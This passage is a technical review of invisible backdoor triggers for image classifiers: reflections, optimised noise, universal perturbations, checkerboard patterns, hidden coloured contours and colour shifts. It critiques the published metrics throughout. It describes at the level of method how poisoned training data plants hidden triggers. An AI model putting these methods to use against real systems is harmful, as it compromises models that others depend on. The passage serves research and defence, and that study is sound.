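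The figures reported for a single example image in the main paper have the same problem. L_2 squared divided by the mean squared error equals the number of values in the image, so the ratio should be the same for every attack. Instead, it is 64 for Turner and colleagues' attack, 111 for the stripes and 178 for Refool. The three L_2 figures for this image also match the averages over 500 images after rounding, which suggests that some of the figures are mislabelled.

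Another problem is that the reported PSNR values are too low for the reported mean squared errors (MSE). Because the logarithm is concave, the average PSNR of a set of images can't be lower than the PSNR of their average MSE. For the mixture of reflections, an MSE of 73.44 implies an average PSNR of at least 29.47 dB, but Liu and colleagues report 24.98 dB. The values in the other three rows are also too low, by 3 to 5 dB. A maximum pixel value below 255 in the PSNR calculation could explain the gap.

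If the PSNR is right and the MSE is wrong, Refool would have no advantage over the stripes, because an average of 24.98 dB means a mean squared error of at least 207, about the same as theirs. The MSE is more believable because the stripes offer an independent check on it, but the reported figure of 62 looks low for the image equation. If the second photograph had an average pixel value of 115 and a standard deviation of 57, which is roughly typical, adding it in focus at strengths spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.4 would give a mean squared error of about 1,000. Liu and colleagues may have used darker photographs or dimmed the reflections further than the equation implies.

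So Refool's published L_1 and L_2 norms shouldn't be compared with those in other papers. Its PSNR could mislead too, since a gap of 4.5 decibels is nearly a threefold difference in squared error. A fair comparison requires measuring the images from every attack with the same program.

None of these scores establishes whether people find the reflections suspicious. Liu and colleagues offer example pictures as evidence but report no test with viewers. They also map the image regions that most influence the network's decision, and find that a reflection shifts these regions less than the stripes or Turner and colleagues' attack does. They count this as another form of stealth, but it concerns the network's behaviour rather than what a person would see.

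### Could an ordinary reflection set it off?

Windows, windscreens and wet roads produce reflections all the time. If any of them could activate the backdoor, the model would make strange errors in normal use, and its owner might investigate. Liu and colleagues tested only reflections from their chosen 200, so they did not measure whether other reflections activate the backdoor.

The results on the Chinese signs suggest that a real reflection might trigger the backdoor, because a network that responds to many reflections it never saw in training has probably learned a fairly general cue. But the 200 reflections were the most effective of 5,000 candidates, and an average reflection could be much weaker.

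The backdoored model for Belgian signs classified 99.51% of clean test images correctly, so accidental activation of the backdoor can have caused it to misclassify at most about one image in 200. Either ordinary reflections rarely activated the backdoor, or few test images contained any.

The closest direct evidence comes from triggers that people wear. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) reports how often other accessories activated backdoors in face recognition models built to respond to a bandana or a pair of sunglasses. More than half of 26 other accessories activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. Only one of the new pairs of sunglasses tested ever activated the sunglasses backdoor.

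The sunglasses did better because three people in the clean training images wore ordinary glasses, so the model learned that something over the eyes does not by itself mean the target label. When the researchers removed those three people and trained new models, all 15 test pairs of sunglasses activated the backdoor every time, and the average rate for the 26 other accessories rose above 50%.

By analogy, a Refool backdoor should be less likely to be triggered by accident if the clean training images already include natural reflections in many classes. Photos taken from inside cars might have plenty, while studio portraits would have almost none. This is only a prediction, since glasses and reflections are very different triggers. Testing it would require real photographs taken through glass, sorted by whether they contain a reflection.

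### Later tests

Testing whether an attacker could deliberately use a real reflection would require the same kind of photograph. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) points out that Refool's reflections came from image editing and that the attack's success in real-world settings needs further investigation.

In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reimplemented a reflection trigger to compare it with other attacks, but they changed it a great deal. They confined the reflection to a small patch and assumed that the attacker trains the model and can assign the target label to any triggered image. With a 3-by-3-pixel patch at 80% transparency, the attack success rate was 52.1% on CIFAR-10 and 42.8% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Elsewhere they report 79.2% for what appears to be the same CIFAR-10 test.

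On ten classes of ImageNet, Pang and colleagues got a success rate of 94.6% with an opaque patch of 3 by 3 pixels. With a patch of 7 by 7 pixels at 80% transparency, they got 11.2%, barely more than the 10% expected from guessing. Their reflection trigger gained more from a larger patch than any other attack did: its success rate rose by over 30 points between 2 by 2 and 5 by 5 pixels, while most others rose by less than 10. They suggest that a reflection of another image is a more constrained pattern and so benefits more from extra room. Refool normally uses the whole picture, so these low scores neither confirm nor refute the original results. *BackdoorBench* implements Refool in a way that is closer to the original, with reflections across the whole picture and correct labels.

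Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also added reflections digitally in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*. Their success rates were only 0% to 46%, even though they altered answers in the training data.

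## How is a trigger made from noise with a very small norm?

Unlike a reflection, which can change a picture a great deal and still look natural, added noise has to be too faint to see, and a network may then fail to learn it. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2020) address this by shaping the noise until an already trained network responds strongly to it. They use the same method in their 2019 paper on steganography and regularization (revised in 2020), where regularization means adding a penalty that keeps the noise small.

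### Exciting one neuron

The attacker starts with a trained classifier. Its second-to-last layer turns a picture into a list of numbers called activations, one per neuron. The final layer computes a score for each label by multiplying these activations by weights and adding up the results. In the network that Li and colleagues used, activations are never negative, so increasing the activation of a neuron with a large positive weight for the target label raises that label's score. They chose the neuron with the largest such weight and found that one neuron was enough.

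An optimiser then adjusts the noise α, which starts as random noise α₀, to minimise

θ‖A(α) − cA(α₀)‖₂ + λ‖α‖_p

A(α) is the chosen neuron's activation when the network's input is the noise alone. The first term is small once the activation has grown to c times its starting value. The second term is the size of the noise under one of the L_p norms, and θ and λ weight the two terms.

The two aims conflict because shrinking the noise also lowers the neuron's activation. Li and colleagues therefore let the first term dominate until the activation has almost stopped growing. They then shift the weight to the second term and shrink the noise in smaller and smaller steps to preserve the gain. They stop when the norm reaches a chosen threshold. A lower threshold hides the noise better but makes it harder for the network to learn.

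Li and colleagues describe a tenfold increase in activation as a workable aim, but in one comparison the activation rose only from 1.09 to 3.49 under an L_2 penalty and from 0.30 to 1.09 under an L_0 penalty. Under an L_infinity penalty, it started at just 0.013 and rose about 17-fold.

To plant the backdoor, the attacker adds the finished noise to randomly chosen training pictures, gives them the target label and retrains the classifier. Every picture gets the same noise, so this is a fixed trigger. Guo and colleagues call this kind of setting full control, because the attacker also trains the model.

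The optimiser works with the noise alone, but the finished classifier receives it on top of a photograph. Li and colleagues added the noise to 10,000 test images to find out whether it still excites the neuron. The neuron's average activation rose from 0.22 to 0.63 with an L_2 trigger, from 0.31 to 0.99 with an L_0 trigger and from 0.20 to 0.72 with an L_infinity trigger. They measured this in the backdoored models, so the retraining may account for some of the rise.

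### Three penalties

The L_2 penalty is the easiest to use. It pulls every noise value towards zero, large values most strongly, which tends to spread the noise thinly over the whole picture.

The L_0 norm counts changed pixels. Shifting a pixel's value slightly doesn't alter that count, so an optimiser that works by small steps can't use it to choose a direction. Li and colleagues instead eliminate pixels one at a time. In each round they optimise the noise, estimate how much each pixel's change contributed to exciting the neuron, and freeze the pixel that contributed least. They repeat this until only a few pixels are free to change. Those few can change a lot, so an L_0 trigger looks more like a handful of dots than like noise.

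The L_infinity norm is awkward for a different reason: it depends only on the largest value. Suppose the two largest values are 1.00 and 0.99. The penalty lowers only the first, while the activation term may be pushing both of them up. After one step the second value is the largest, so the penalty switches to that one and the first can rise again. Li and colleagues found that the optimiser soon got stuck swinging between two poor solutions. They replaced the penalty with

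λ Σ max(α_i − ϱ, 0)

which acts on every value above a ceiling ϱ at the same time. Once all the values are below the ceiling, they lower it by a tenth and start again. As written, the formula limits only positive values. That agrees with another step in the method, which confines the noise to values between 0 and 255, but it would mean that the trigger can only brighten a picture.

### Success by norm

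Li and colleagues tested the triggers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB (German traffic signs). Before poisoning, their classifiers had accuracies of 92.48%, 73.44% and 95.31% respectively.

With L_2 norms from 1 to 10, the attack success rate was above 90% in every test on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On the traffic sign dataset, it passed 80% only when the norm exceeded 9. Clean accuracy stayed close to the original on all three datasets.

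The L_0 triggers, with norms of 1 to 5, did better. On CIFAR-100 the success rate rose to 100% as the norm grew, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.58 points. The network also learned these triggers faster. Li and colleagues suggest that triggers with regular shapes are easier for both networks and people to pick out.

For L_infinity, they searched for the smallest norm that gave a success rate above 90%. The optimiser still got stuck at norms below 0.6, so their main results for this version use norms above 0.6.

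The finding that traffic signs need an L_2 norm above 9 applies to one network and one way of poisoning it, and it may depend heavily on the network. In a separate test for a detector called Neural Cleanse, Li and colleagues attacked a smaller network on the same signs with 10% of the images poisoned, and an L_2 norm of 1 gave a success rate of 91.92%.

Another comparison gives the L_2 norm of one trigger of each kind. The clean accuracies suggest that this comparison used CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues built on the Trojaning attack, a 2017 method that shapes a visible patch to excite chosen neurons.

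| Trigger | L_2 norm | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_2 version | 20.0 | 96.44% | 91.02% |
| L_0 version | 24.0 | 99.77% | 91.17% |
| L_infinity version | 6.1 | 99.50% | 91.18% |
| Trojaning attack | 23.7 | 100% | 91.51% |

The L_infinity trigger had less than a third of the L_2 trigger's norm, even though only the L_2 version penalises that norm directly. The L_2 trigger's norm is exactly 20, so Li and colleagues probably chose to stop there and could have shrunk it further. Even at this larger size, the L_2 trigger had a lower success rate than the L_infinity trigger.

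### PASS and LPIPS scores

Li and colleagues used PASS and LPIPS to score three of their triggers, one with an L_2 norm of 10, one with an L_0 norm of 5 and one with an L_infinity norm of 0.1. Identical images would have a PASS of 1 and an LPIPS of 0.

| Dataset | Score | Trojaning | L_2 = 10 | L_0 = 5 | L_infinity = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PASS | 0.9610 | 0.9980 | 0.9908 | 0.9900 |
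| CIFAR-10 | LPIPS | 0.0414 | 0.0156 | 0.0313 | 0.0295 |
| CIFAR-100 | PASS | 0.9543 | 0.9972 | 0.9897 | 0.9685 |
| CIFAR-100 | LPIPS | 0.0403 | 0.0134 | 0.0259 | 0.0228 |
| GTSRB | PASS | 0.8920 | 0.9911 | 0.9614 | 0.8904 |
| GTSRB | LPIPS | 0.0321 | 0.0062 | 0.0257 | 0.0286 |

The L_2 trigger has the best scores throughout. Li and colleagues write that their triggers beat the Trojaning patch on both scores, but on GTSRB the L_infinity trigger has a slightly worse PASS than the patch. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the L_0 trigger is better than the L_infinity trigger on one score and worse on the other.

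For the L_2 version, these scores can reasonably be read together with the success rates, since noise with a norm below 5 should look no worse than noise with a norm of 10. This doesn't hold for the L_infinity version, because its main success rates come from norms at least six times the one Li and colleagues scored.

### What units are the norms in?

As mentioned earlier, it is unclear what pixel scale these norms refer to. The L_infinity ceiling adds to the confusion: it starts at 1, which is the whole brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a single level if they run from 0 to 255. For a CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 values, the published norms would mean the following, where a level is one step on the 0–255 scale:

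| Published norm | If values run from 0 to 1 | If values run from 0 to 255 |
|---|---|---|
| L_2 = 5, spread evenly | 23 levels per value (PSNR 20.9 dB) | 0.09 levels per value (PSNR 69.0 dB) |
| L_infinity = 0.1 | up to 25.5 levels | up to 0.1 levels |
| L_infinity = 0.11 to 0.15 | up to 28 to 38 levels | up to 0.11 to 0.15 levels |
| L_infinity = 0.6 | up to 153 levels | up to 0.6 levels |

If values run from 0 to 255, noise with an L_2 norm of 5 would have to be concentrated in a few places to survive rounding, because changing only 25 values by one level each gives that norm.

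The visual scores fit neither scale. If values run from 0 to 1, the CIFAR-10 trigger with an L_2 of 10 changes each value by 46 levels on average. By the SSIM formula, random noise of that strength should score only about 0.7 even in a strongly textured window, yet the trigger's PASS is 0.9980. Li and colleagues also scored a single altered pixel on CIFAR-10, which got a worse score of 0.9916 even though its L_2 can't exceed 1.7 on this scale.

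If pixel values run from 0 to 255, the same noise trigger should be harder to see than the hidden-text trigger, which flips about half the lowest bits in an image and so has an L_2 norm of at least 39. But the noise has an LPIPS of 0.0156, about a hundred times the text trigger's 0.00014. Optimised noise may well disturb the network behind LPIPS more than text bits do, but the gap is large and the opposite of what we would expect from the L_2 norms.

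Normalised pixel values don't explain both results either. With a standard deviation of 0.25, an L_infinity of 0.1 becomes about 6 levels, which is consistent with its PASS of 0.9900. But an L_2 of 10 becomes nearly 12 levels per value, which is too much for a PASS of 0.9980. Perhaps Li and colleagues measured different triggers on different scales.

The L_infinity values are also inconsistent. Li and colleagues use 0.1 for the visual scores, say they tested thresholds from 0.11 to 0.15, show an example picture at 0.16, and report their main success rates above 0.6. On any scale, if none of 3,072 values exceeds 0.1, their L_2 norm can't exceed 0.1 × √3072, or 5.5. The L_infinity trigger in the comparison above has an L_2 norm of 6.1, so if it was made for CIFAR-10, its largest value must be at least 0.109. That fits the range from 0.11 to 0.15, and "0.1" may be 0.11 rounded down.

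Rounding can't explain the 0.6 figure, however. The claim that optimisation fails below 0.6 contradicts the same paper's use of smaller triggers. On the smaller traffic-sign network, a trigger listed as 0.1 had a success rate of 98.57%. Until somebody measures the original images again, the norms are useful only for comparing Li and colleagues' L_2 triggers with each other.

### A grid of dots and a universal perturbation

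Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, changed pixel values by at most 6 or 10 levels out of 255 and tried two kinds of pattern.

The static mask divides the picture into small squares and brightens the same pixel in each. In the illustrated example, the squares are 2 by 2 pixels, and one pixel in four becomes 10 levels brighter. The idea is that image networks are good at picking up repeated local patterns.

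The other pattern is a universal perturbation, meaning a single piece of noise that pushes many different pictures towards the same wrong label. Liao and colleagues compute it for one source class and one target class. Their program goes through pictures x of the source class and adds the noise found so far, v. If a classifier f does not yet give the target label t, the program looks for the smallest extra change r that would produce it:

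minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + v + r) = t

To find r, it treats the boundary between the two classes as flat near the picture and takes the shortest step towards it. It adds r to v, cuts back any value that exceeds the limit, and moves on to the next picture. With a loose enough limit, v could change labels without any backdoor, but with a tight limit it only brings pictures closer to the boundary, and the network must be trained on the poisoned images before v changes their labels. An attacker who can't see the victim's network can use a substitute to compute the noise.

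On German traffic signs, with changes of up to 10 levels, the universal perturbation redirected more than 90% of the source class in most settings and lowered clean accuracy by about one point or less. The static mask redirected at most 88.22% and lowered clean accuracy by up to 3.1 points. These figures are averages over five pairs of classes. When the attacker knew neither the training data nor the network, the universal perturbation needed 6,000 poisoned images, or 2.8% of the training set, to pass 90%.

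These figures are for an easier task than the one Li and colleagues' attack faces, which is to redirect pictures from every class. Liao and colleagues also planted backdoors while a working model was receiving updates, and noted that these backdoors gradually fade if clean updates continue after the poisoning stops.

### Random patterns spread over the picture

In *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) object that a defender could find the static mask by trying every square size and brightness, and that the universal perturbation is slow to compute. Their trigger needs no optimisation. They draw a random pattern of +m and −m, where m is between 1 and 10 levels. They then repeat each value over a small block of pixels, mirror the pattern and add it to the picture.

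They explain why such faint noise can work with a very simple detector. It multiplies each value in the picture by the matching value in the trigger and adds up the results. The trigger's contribution to the total grows in proportion to its number of values, M, while the picture's own contribution is random and grows only with √M. Without repeated blocks, the detector's success rate is

1 − Q((m/2)√(M/C))

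Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z, and C is the average squared pixel value, about 21,700 if all brightnesses are equally likely. With m = 2, the formula gives about 65% for a 32 by 32 colour image and 99.6% for a 224 by 224 one, so fainter triggers can work in larger images.

A network can achieve a higher success rate than the formula predicts. Wang and colleagues' version for repeated blocks implies a success rate of about 85% on CIFAR-10 at m = 1, but they measured 92.48%. The formula treats neighbouring pixels as unrelated. In real photographs they are usually alike, and a network could use this similarity to cancel out much of the picture and leave the trigger.

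On CIFAR-10, the success rate stayed between 91% and 97% as m rose from 1 to 6, and it didn't rise steadily. On Belgian traffic signs, it rose from 90.74% at m = 2 to 98.58% at m = 3. Over the same step, the average SSIM fell from 0.992 to 0.984 and LPIPS rose from 0.008 to 0.019. All these attacks gave the target label to 5% of the training images.

Wang and colleagues' similarity scores for handwritten digits are unreliable. Several match, to six decimal places, the scores they list for other attacks on a traffic sign, which looks like a copying error.

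### The checkerboard

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, turn the likeness of neighbouring pixels into a rule for designing the trigger. They look for a pattern δ that stands out as much as possible from the natural variation in photographs. Their measure of this is

(α²/2) δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

where α is the strength of the trigger and Σ describes how pixel values vary together across natural images. The value is high when the pattern shifts images in a direction in which they rarely differ by themselves.

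Estimating Σ would take a lot of data, so Yang and colleagues assume only that each pixel tends to resemble the ones above, below and beside it. They also use the same pattern for red, green and blue. For a pattern g with values between −1 and 1, the task then becomes to maximise

λ Σ (g_i − g_j)² + β Σ g_i²

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbours and the second over single pixels, and λ and β are positive. Two neighbours can differ by at most 2, when one is 1 and the other is −1. A checkerboard of single pixels achieves this for every pair at once, so it and its negative are the best possible patterns. They can be found without training a network or looking at any pictures.

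This is a clean-label attack. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues added the pattern at a strength of 10 levels to 20 training images of the target class. The attack success rate was 95.72%, and even one poisoned image gave 74.41%. On 100 ImageNet classes, they used a strength of 16 levels and 520 images, and the rate was 83.76%. Those 520 images are only 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the target class. Transformers learned the trigger less well. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the attack success rate on ViT-Small was 35.77%.

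The mathematics shows that the checkerboard stands out most under the assumptions, which doesn't guarantee that a network will learn it best. Yang and colleagues therefore compared it with other patterns of the same maximum strength, again with 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images:

| Pattern | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.64% |
| Random black and white speckle | 4.15% |
| Checkerboard of 2-by-2-pixel squares | 33.93% |
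| Horizontal stripes | 58.44% |
| Vertical stripes | 84.01% |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 95.72% |

The theory treats horizontal and vertical stripes as equal, so the gap of 26 points between them must come from something it leaves out.

Under the same limits, Barni and colleagues' soft stripes scored 0.36% and Turner and colleagues' attack scored 0.57%. This is a harsh test, because both attacks originally used far more poisoned images, but it does show that the checkerboard needs much less poisoning.

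It is less certain whether people would notice the checkerboard. At a strength of 10, neighbouring pixels move 20 levels apart, and people in the study of faces described earlier did somewhat better than chance with noise of up to 8 levels. But the checkerboard is as fine as a pattern in an image file can be, and the eye is less sensitive to very fine patterns. This helps less when a viewer enlarges a small picture.

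### Changes of a single level

*Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (Zhong, Qian and Zhang, 2022) describes the smallest trigger of this kind. The trigger changes a small share of a picture's pixel values by one level each, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record.

A neural network assigns each value in the picture a probability of going up by one and a probability of going down by one, and a random draw then decides the change. Zhong and colleagues chose random draws because a network that produced the noise directly would output fractions, and rounding them would badly distort changes this small. The attacker trains this network together with the classifier, with a penalty on the number of changes. The trigger depends on the picture, but a fresh draw for the same picture works about as well as the previous one.

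On German traffic signs of 128 by 128 pixels, the attack success rate was 99.87% and the trigger changed 0.73% of the values. Zhong and colleagues describe this share as less than 1%, but it was 2.13% on CelebA, a dataset of faces. Clean accuracy fell by about half a percentage point on both datasets. Without the penalty, the trigger changed close to 50% of the values. With a much stronger penalty, the classifier could not learn the trigger. A trigger this slight would probably not survive lossy compression or resizing.

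These papers give their units, so their triggers can be put on a common scale. The table lists the L_2 norm that each change would have on a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 255, and the corresponding PSNR. Li and colleagues' L_2 norm of 5 appears twice, once for each pixel scale it might refer to.

| Trigger | Change to the image | L_2 norm | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, traffic signs | 0.73% of values by 1 level | 4.7 | 69.5 dB |
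| Li and colleagues, if values run from 0 to 255 | not stated | 5 | 69.0 dB |
| Wang and colleagues, m = 4 | most values by 4 levels | at most 222 | at least 36.1 dB |
| Liao and colleagues, static mask | a quarter of values by 10 levels | 277 | 34.2 dB |
| Liao and colleagues, universal perturbation | all values by up to 10 levels | at most 554 | at least 28.1 dB |
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | all values by 10 levels | 554 | 28.1 dB |
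| Li and colleagues, if values run from 0 to 1 | not stated | 1,275 | 20.9 dB |

Li and colleagues' trigger is either about as faint as the faintest one in the table or more than twice as strong as the checkerboard, depending on the scale.

The order also reflects what the attacker controls. Zhong and colleagues train the classifier themselves and can fit it to almost imperceptible changes, while Yang and colleagues alter 20 correctly labelled pictures and need a far stronger pattern. The same difference explains why random noise worked in one paper and mostly failed in another. Wang and colleagues' random blocks, at 4 levels, succeeded more than 95% of the time with 2,500 wrongly labelled images. Yang and colleagues' random speckle, at 10 levels, succeeded 4.15% of the time with 20 correctly labelled images.

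## How can colour hidden in an image's contours act as a trigger?

Most of the noise triggers described so far are the same whatever the picture shows. In *Poison Ink*, Zhang and colleagues instead build the trigger from the picture's outlines. They trace the edges in one colour and use a neural network to hide the coloured outlines in the picture. The outlines differ from picture to picture but the colour stays the same, so the colour can encode the target label.

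### From outlines to a poisoned picture

Zhang and colleagues find the outlines with the Sobel operator, a standard edge detector. At each pixel, it compares the three neighbours on the left with the three on the right, counting the middle one double, and then does the same for the neighbours above and below. If the two differences are g_x and g_y, the strength of the edge is

√(g_x² + g_y²)

This is large where the brightness changes abruptly, as at the rim of a traffic sign, and close to zero on a plain surface. The attacker then fills the edges with the chosen colour:

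p = E(x) ⊗ C

E(x) is the edge drawing of the picture x, C is the colour, and ⊗ means filling the edges with that colour. Most of the experiments used a muted green, RGB (80, 160, 80), for C.

A hiding network takes the picture x and the drawing p and produces a poisoned picture x′ that should look like x, whereas pasting p onto x would leave obvious green lines. On CIFAR-10, x′ had a PSNR of 42.95 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of about 2 levels out of 255, so nobody would see green lines in it.

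### Training the network that hides the ink

The hiding network has to keep the picture looking the same and still leave a usable trace of the colour. Zhang and colleagues penalise the average size of the pixel changes, |x′ − x|, to keep the picture looking the same. If that were the only penalty, the network could reduce it to zero by returning the picture unchanged.

A second network, the extractor, rules this out. Given a poisoned picture, it must reproduce the coloured drawing p, and given a clean picture, it must produce a fixed blank map B. If G is the extractor, its error is

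‖G(x′) − p‖₂ + λ‖G(x) − B‖₂

where λ weights the two parts. Zhang and colleagues train both networks to reduce this error, so the hiding network has to leave enough ink for the extractor to find.

A third network, the discriminator, tries to tell clean pictures from poisoned ones. It estimates the probability D that a picture is clean, and training pushes it to raise

log D(x) + log(1 − D(x′))

while the hiding network learns to lower the same quantity by producing pictures that pass as clean. This adversarial loss turned out to matter much less than the simple penalty on pixel changes. Adding it to the penalty raised the PSNR on CIFAR-10 from 41.24 to 42.95 dB. With the adversarial loss in place of the penalty, the PSNR was 8.18 dB, which means the pictures were badly damaged.

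During training, the poisoned pictures are also cropped, resized, flipped or rotated at random before they reach the extractor, so the hiding network learns to embed coloured contours that survive these distortions. Because the network trains on many colours, the attacker can later pick any colour without retraining it.

The attacker keeps only the hiding network and uses it to add the ink to some of the victim's training pictures, which get the target label. Later, the attacker uses it to add the ink to pictures submitted to the finished classifier. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't change how the victim trains the classifier and knows nothing about its design.

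### Why put the trigger in the outlines?

Colour in an image's contours can work as a trigger partly because flipping the picture mirrors the object but leaves the same colour on its outlines. A patch in the bottom right corner would instead move to the bottom left, where the classifier may not recognise it.

Outlines also lie in busy parts of the picture, where small changes are harder to see. A trigger there can also be harder for the classifier to learn, as happened with Barni and colleagues' brightness ramp on traffic signs. Zhang and colleagues still expected the classifier to learn the coloured outlines easily, because the early layers of an image network respond strongly to edges. They also cite evidence that these networks recognise objects more by texture than by shape, and conclude that colouring the outlines should do little harm to ordinary classification.

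These are sensible reasons to expect the design to work, but nothing in the training forces the hiding network to put its changes on the outlines. The network receives the drawing as an input and can alter any pixel.

### Four datasets and ten colours

Zhang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images in each dataset, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR-10. They used 500 people from the face dataset VGG-Face, 13 classes of German traffic signs from GTSRB, and 100 classes from ImageNet.

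| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy without poisoning | Clean accuracy with the backdoor | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 91.41% | 92.92% | 99.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 91.41% | 90.87% | 99.89% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNeXt | 95.53% | 95.05% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 90.06% | 89.47% | 99.76% |
| GTSRB | VGG-19 | 87.71% | 88.74% | 98.63% |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 80.84% | 80.56% | 98.48% |
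| VGG-Face | VGG-19 | 92.73% | 92.41% | 99.44% |

The attack success rate was above 98% in every case, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.6 points. The two rises in clean accuracy probably mean little. The traffic-sign test set has only 293 images, so a gain of one point is about three images. On CIFAR-10, the paper gives the same unpoisoned accuracy for VGG-19 and ResNet-18, so one figure may be a copying error.

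The attack also worked on a classifier that was already trained. When Zhang and colleagues continued training a VGG-19 on the poisoned data, the attack's success rate was close to 100% after 16 passes through the training set.

Another test on CIFAR-10 used ten colours, one for each label, so the attacker could choose which wrong label the classifier gave by choosing the colour. For most labels the attack worked about as well as it did with a single colour, and clean accuracy was 91.91%, compared with 93.17% for the single-colour attack. This is good evidence that the classifier responds to the colour itself. A picture of a truck has the same outlines whichever label the attacker wants, so a classifier that responded only to some disturbance along the edges couldn't have told the ten triggers apart.

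### Are the outlines necessary?

To test whether the outlines matter, Zhang and colleagues hid one fixed image in every picture instead of the edge drawing. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 13.42%.

That is close to no effect. The success rates seem to include images from the target class, as Refool's may too, since 98.63% for traffic signs is 289 out of the full 293. If so, a trigger that did nothing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10.

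So hiding an arbitrary picture was not enough. But the fixed image differed from the edge drawing in several ways: it didn't follow the outlines, it didn't vary with the picture, and it wasn't made of lines in a single colour. It is also unclear whether Zhang and colleagues retrained the hiding network for it. If they didn't, the network had to hide a kind of image it wasn't trained on. If they did, the extractor could have memorised the image, and the hiding network would have needed to leave only a very faint sign that the picture was poisoned. Either could explain the failure even if edges play no special role.

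*Spy-Watermark* (2024) comes close to the missing comparison with contour-based triggers, because its hiding network mixes a watermark into the picture without using outlines. An extractor must recover the watermark from poisoned pictures and return a blank from clean ones, and the training includes distortions such as rotation and resizing. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and ten classes of ImageNet, so a hidden pattern can work without following the outlines.

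The watermark was somewhat easier to learn, though, because it changed the images more. Its PSNR on CIFAR-10 was 38.73 dB, so its squared error was about 2.6 times that of Poison Ink. Using the contours might still help when the change has to be very small.

Zhang and colleagues give further evidence that using the outlines helps. They also tried Li, Li and colleagues' hidden-string trigger, which relies on a hiding network too but ignores the picture's structure. They report that it failed on CIFAR-10, but give no figure. In the tests for *Spy-Watermark*, the same attack had a success rate of 98.6% on CIFAR-10. The two results need not conflict, because the hidden-string trigger in those tests had a PSNR of only 24.83 dB, or about 65 times the squared error of Poison Ink, and a trigger that strong is much easier for a classifier to learn.

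### Where does the ink end up?

The extractor can redraw the coloured outlines from a poisoned picture, but this doesn't prove that the hidden signal lies along them. A poisoned picture looks almost the same as the clean one, so the extractor can trace the outlines from the picture itself. The hiding network only needs to encode the colour, which is three numbers, and it could do so anywhere in the picture, for example as a faint tint over the background.

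Zhang and colleagues tested a possible defence by locating the edges in poisoned pictures with the Sobel operator and replacing the pixels there with the clean originals. The attack still succeeded 66.39% of the time, and 57.28% of the time when the edge pixels were painted plain grey instead. They conclude that these steps don't remove all of the ink.

The drop from nearly 100% suggests that the edges contain part of the trigger, but much of it must be elsewhere. Some of the rest may be just beside the edges, in pixels that the edge detector didn't mark. Two other edge detectors, Scharr and Prewitt, gave similar results (65.57% and 67.76%), so the choice of detector probably isn't the main explanation.

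Most of the trigger's resistance to resizing comes from training the hiding network with random distortions, so the claim that outlines make the trigger naturally resistant to distortion is also only partly right. When Zhang and colleagues trained the network without distortions, resizing a poisoned picture cut the success rate from 99.95% to 43.73%, although the outlines were still there. That is well above the 10% expected from a trigger with no effect, and the outlines may explain why. Even when the hiding network was trained with distortions, shrinking and padding the picture cut success to 39.82% if the victim's classifier had not trained on distorted pictures too.

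Two experiments missing from the ablations in *Poison Ink* would better separate the causes. In one, the same hiding network would hide a uniform colour with no outlines. If this worked equally well, the outlines would be unnecessary. In the other, the network would hide the coloured outlines of a different photograph. If this failed, that would suggest that the coloured outlines have to match the image's own contours.

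Other researchers have criticised Poison Ink without running it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Color Backdoor*, object that it needs 10% of the training images. That is too high, since Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 94.22% at 3%, although the attack fails at 1%. *Spy-Watermark* groups it with triggers that data corruption easily destroys, but leaves it out of its comparison of ten earlier attacks. All the Poison Ink results above come from Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

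### Shifting every colour at once

Jiang and colleagues use colour in a much simpler way. Their trigger adds the same three numbers to every pixel:

(p₁, p₂, p₃) → (p₁ + t₁, p₂ + t₂, p₃ + t₃)

The three values can be red, green and blue, or the coordinates of another colour system. Most of the tests use LUV, which separates lightness from colour. The resulting image looks like a photograph with a filter or a different white balance. The method relies on the finding that people recognise objects mainly by shape, so they may accept an odd colour as long as the object looks right.

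To choose the shift, a program briefly trains a substitute classifier with each candidate and favours the shifts that it learns best. Candidates lose points if the poisoned pictures become too different from the originals. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the attack success rates were as follows:

| Dataset | Shift chosen by the search | Shift chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.55% | 92.02% |
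| CIFAR-100 | 96.27% | 83.54% |
| GTSRB | 99.70% | 91.33% |
| ImageNet | 98.16% | 87.09% |

Even a random shift worked more than 80% of the time, so classifiers evidently learn an overall tint easily. Clean accuracy fell by a percentage point or less on the three datasets of small images and by about 2.6 points on ImageNet.

These pictures change far more than those in *Poison Ink*. *Rethinking the Design of Backdoor Triggers and Adversarial Perturbations*, a longer account of the work, sets default limits of at least 20 dB for PSNR and at least 0.9 for SSIM. A PSNR of 20 dB allows a typical change of about 25 levels, compared with about 2 for Poison Ink on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, raising the minimum PSNR to 24 dB, with slightly stricter limits on the other scores, lowered the success rate from 98.16% to 90.66%.

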